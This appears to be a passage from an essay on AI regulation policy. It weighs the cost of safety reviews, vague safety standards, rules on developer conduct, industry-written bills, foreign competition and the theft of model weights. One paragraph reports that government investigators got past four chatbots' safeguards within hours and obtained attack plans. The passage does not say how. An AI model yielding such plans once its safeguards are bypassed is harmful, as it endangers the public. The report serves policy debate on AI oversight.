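If a model would be worth $20 billion a year to society, a month's review costs about $1.7 billion in delayed benefits. On expected value, the review is justified if it lowers the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by at least 1 in 60,000. That is a small reduction, but a regulator could defend almost any requirement with the same arithmetic, so critics are entitled to some evidence that a particular review would lower the risk.

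Vague standards are a more serious problem. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants to ban new models unless their developers prove that safeguards stop people from using them to plan violence. NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026) reports that government investigators got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots within about 12 hours and obtained detailed plans for an attack. Hassan's rule would keep all four off the market if officials read it strictly, but any plausible document might satisfy a loose reading.

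Rules about a developer's conduct are easier to write than rules about how safe a model is. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but would still support concrete requirements to secure training systems, watch for unauthorised agents and report serious incidents. A developer can check whether it has met these requirements, and they would have been useful in July 2026.

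Desai suspects that American companies want rules because they are losing customers to cheaper Chinese models and would like to write the barriers to competitors themselves. Suspicion is sensible when a company drafts the law that will govern it. Anthropic's June framework, on which its bill is based, at least spares start-ups. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a small company with a dangerous model would also escape the rules.

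Foreign competition limits what any one country can achieve by slowing down. If its developers are six months ahead, they can pause for three months and keep their lead, but a year's pause would put them behind, and foreign developers would still build the dangerous system unless they paused too. The EU can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell in Europe, but it can't control what they do with a model at home.

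The same argument supports better security. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a pause in the United States could leave its rivals with the same models and more time to use them. A government that wants to slow its own developers should therefore make them secure their weights first.
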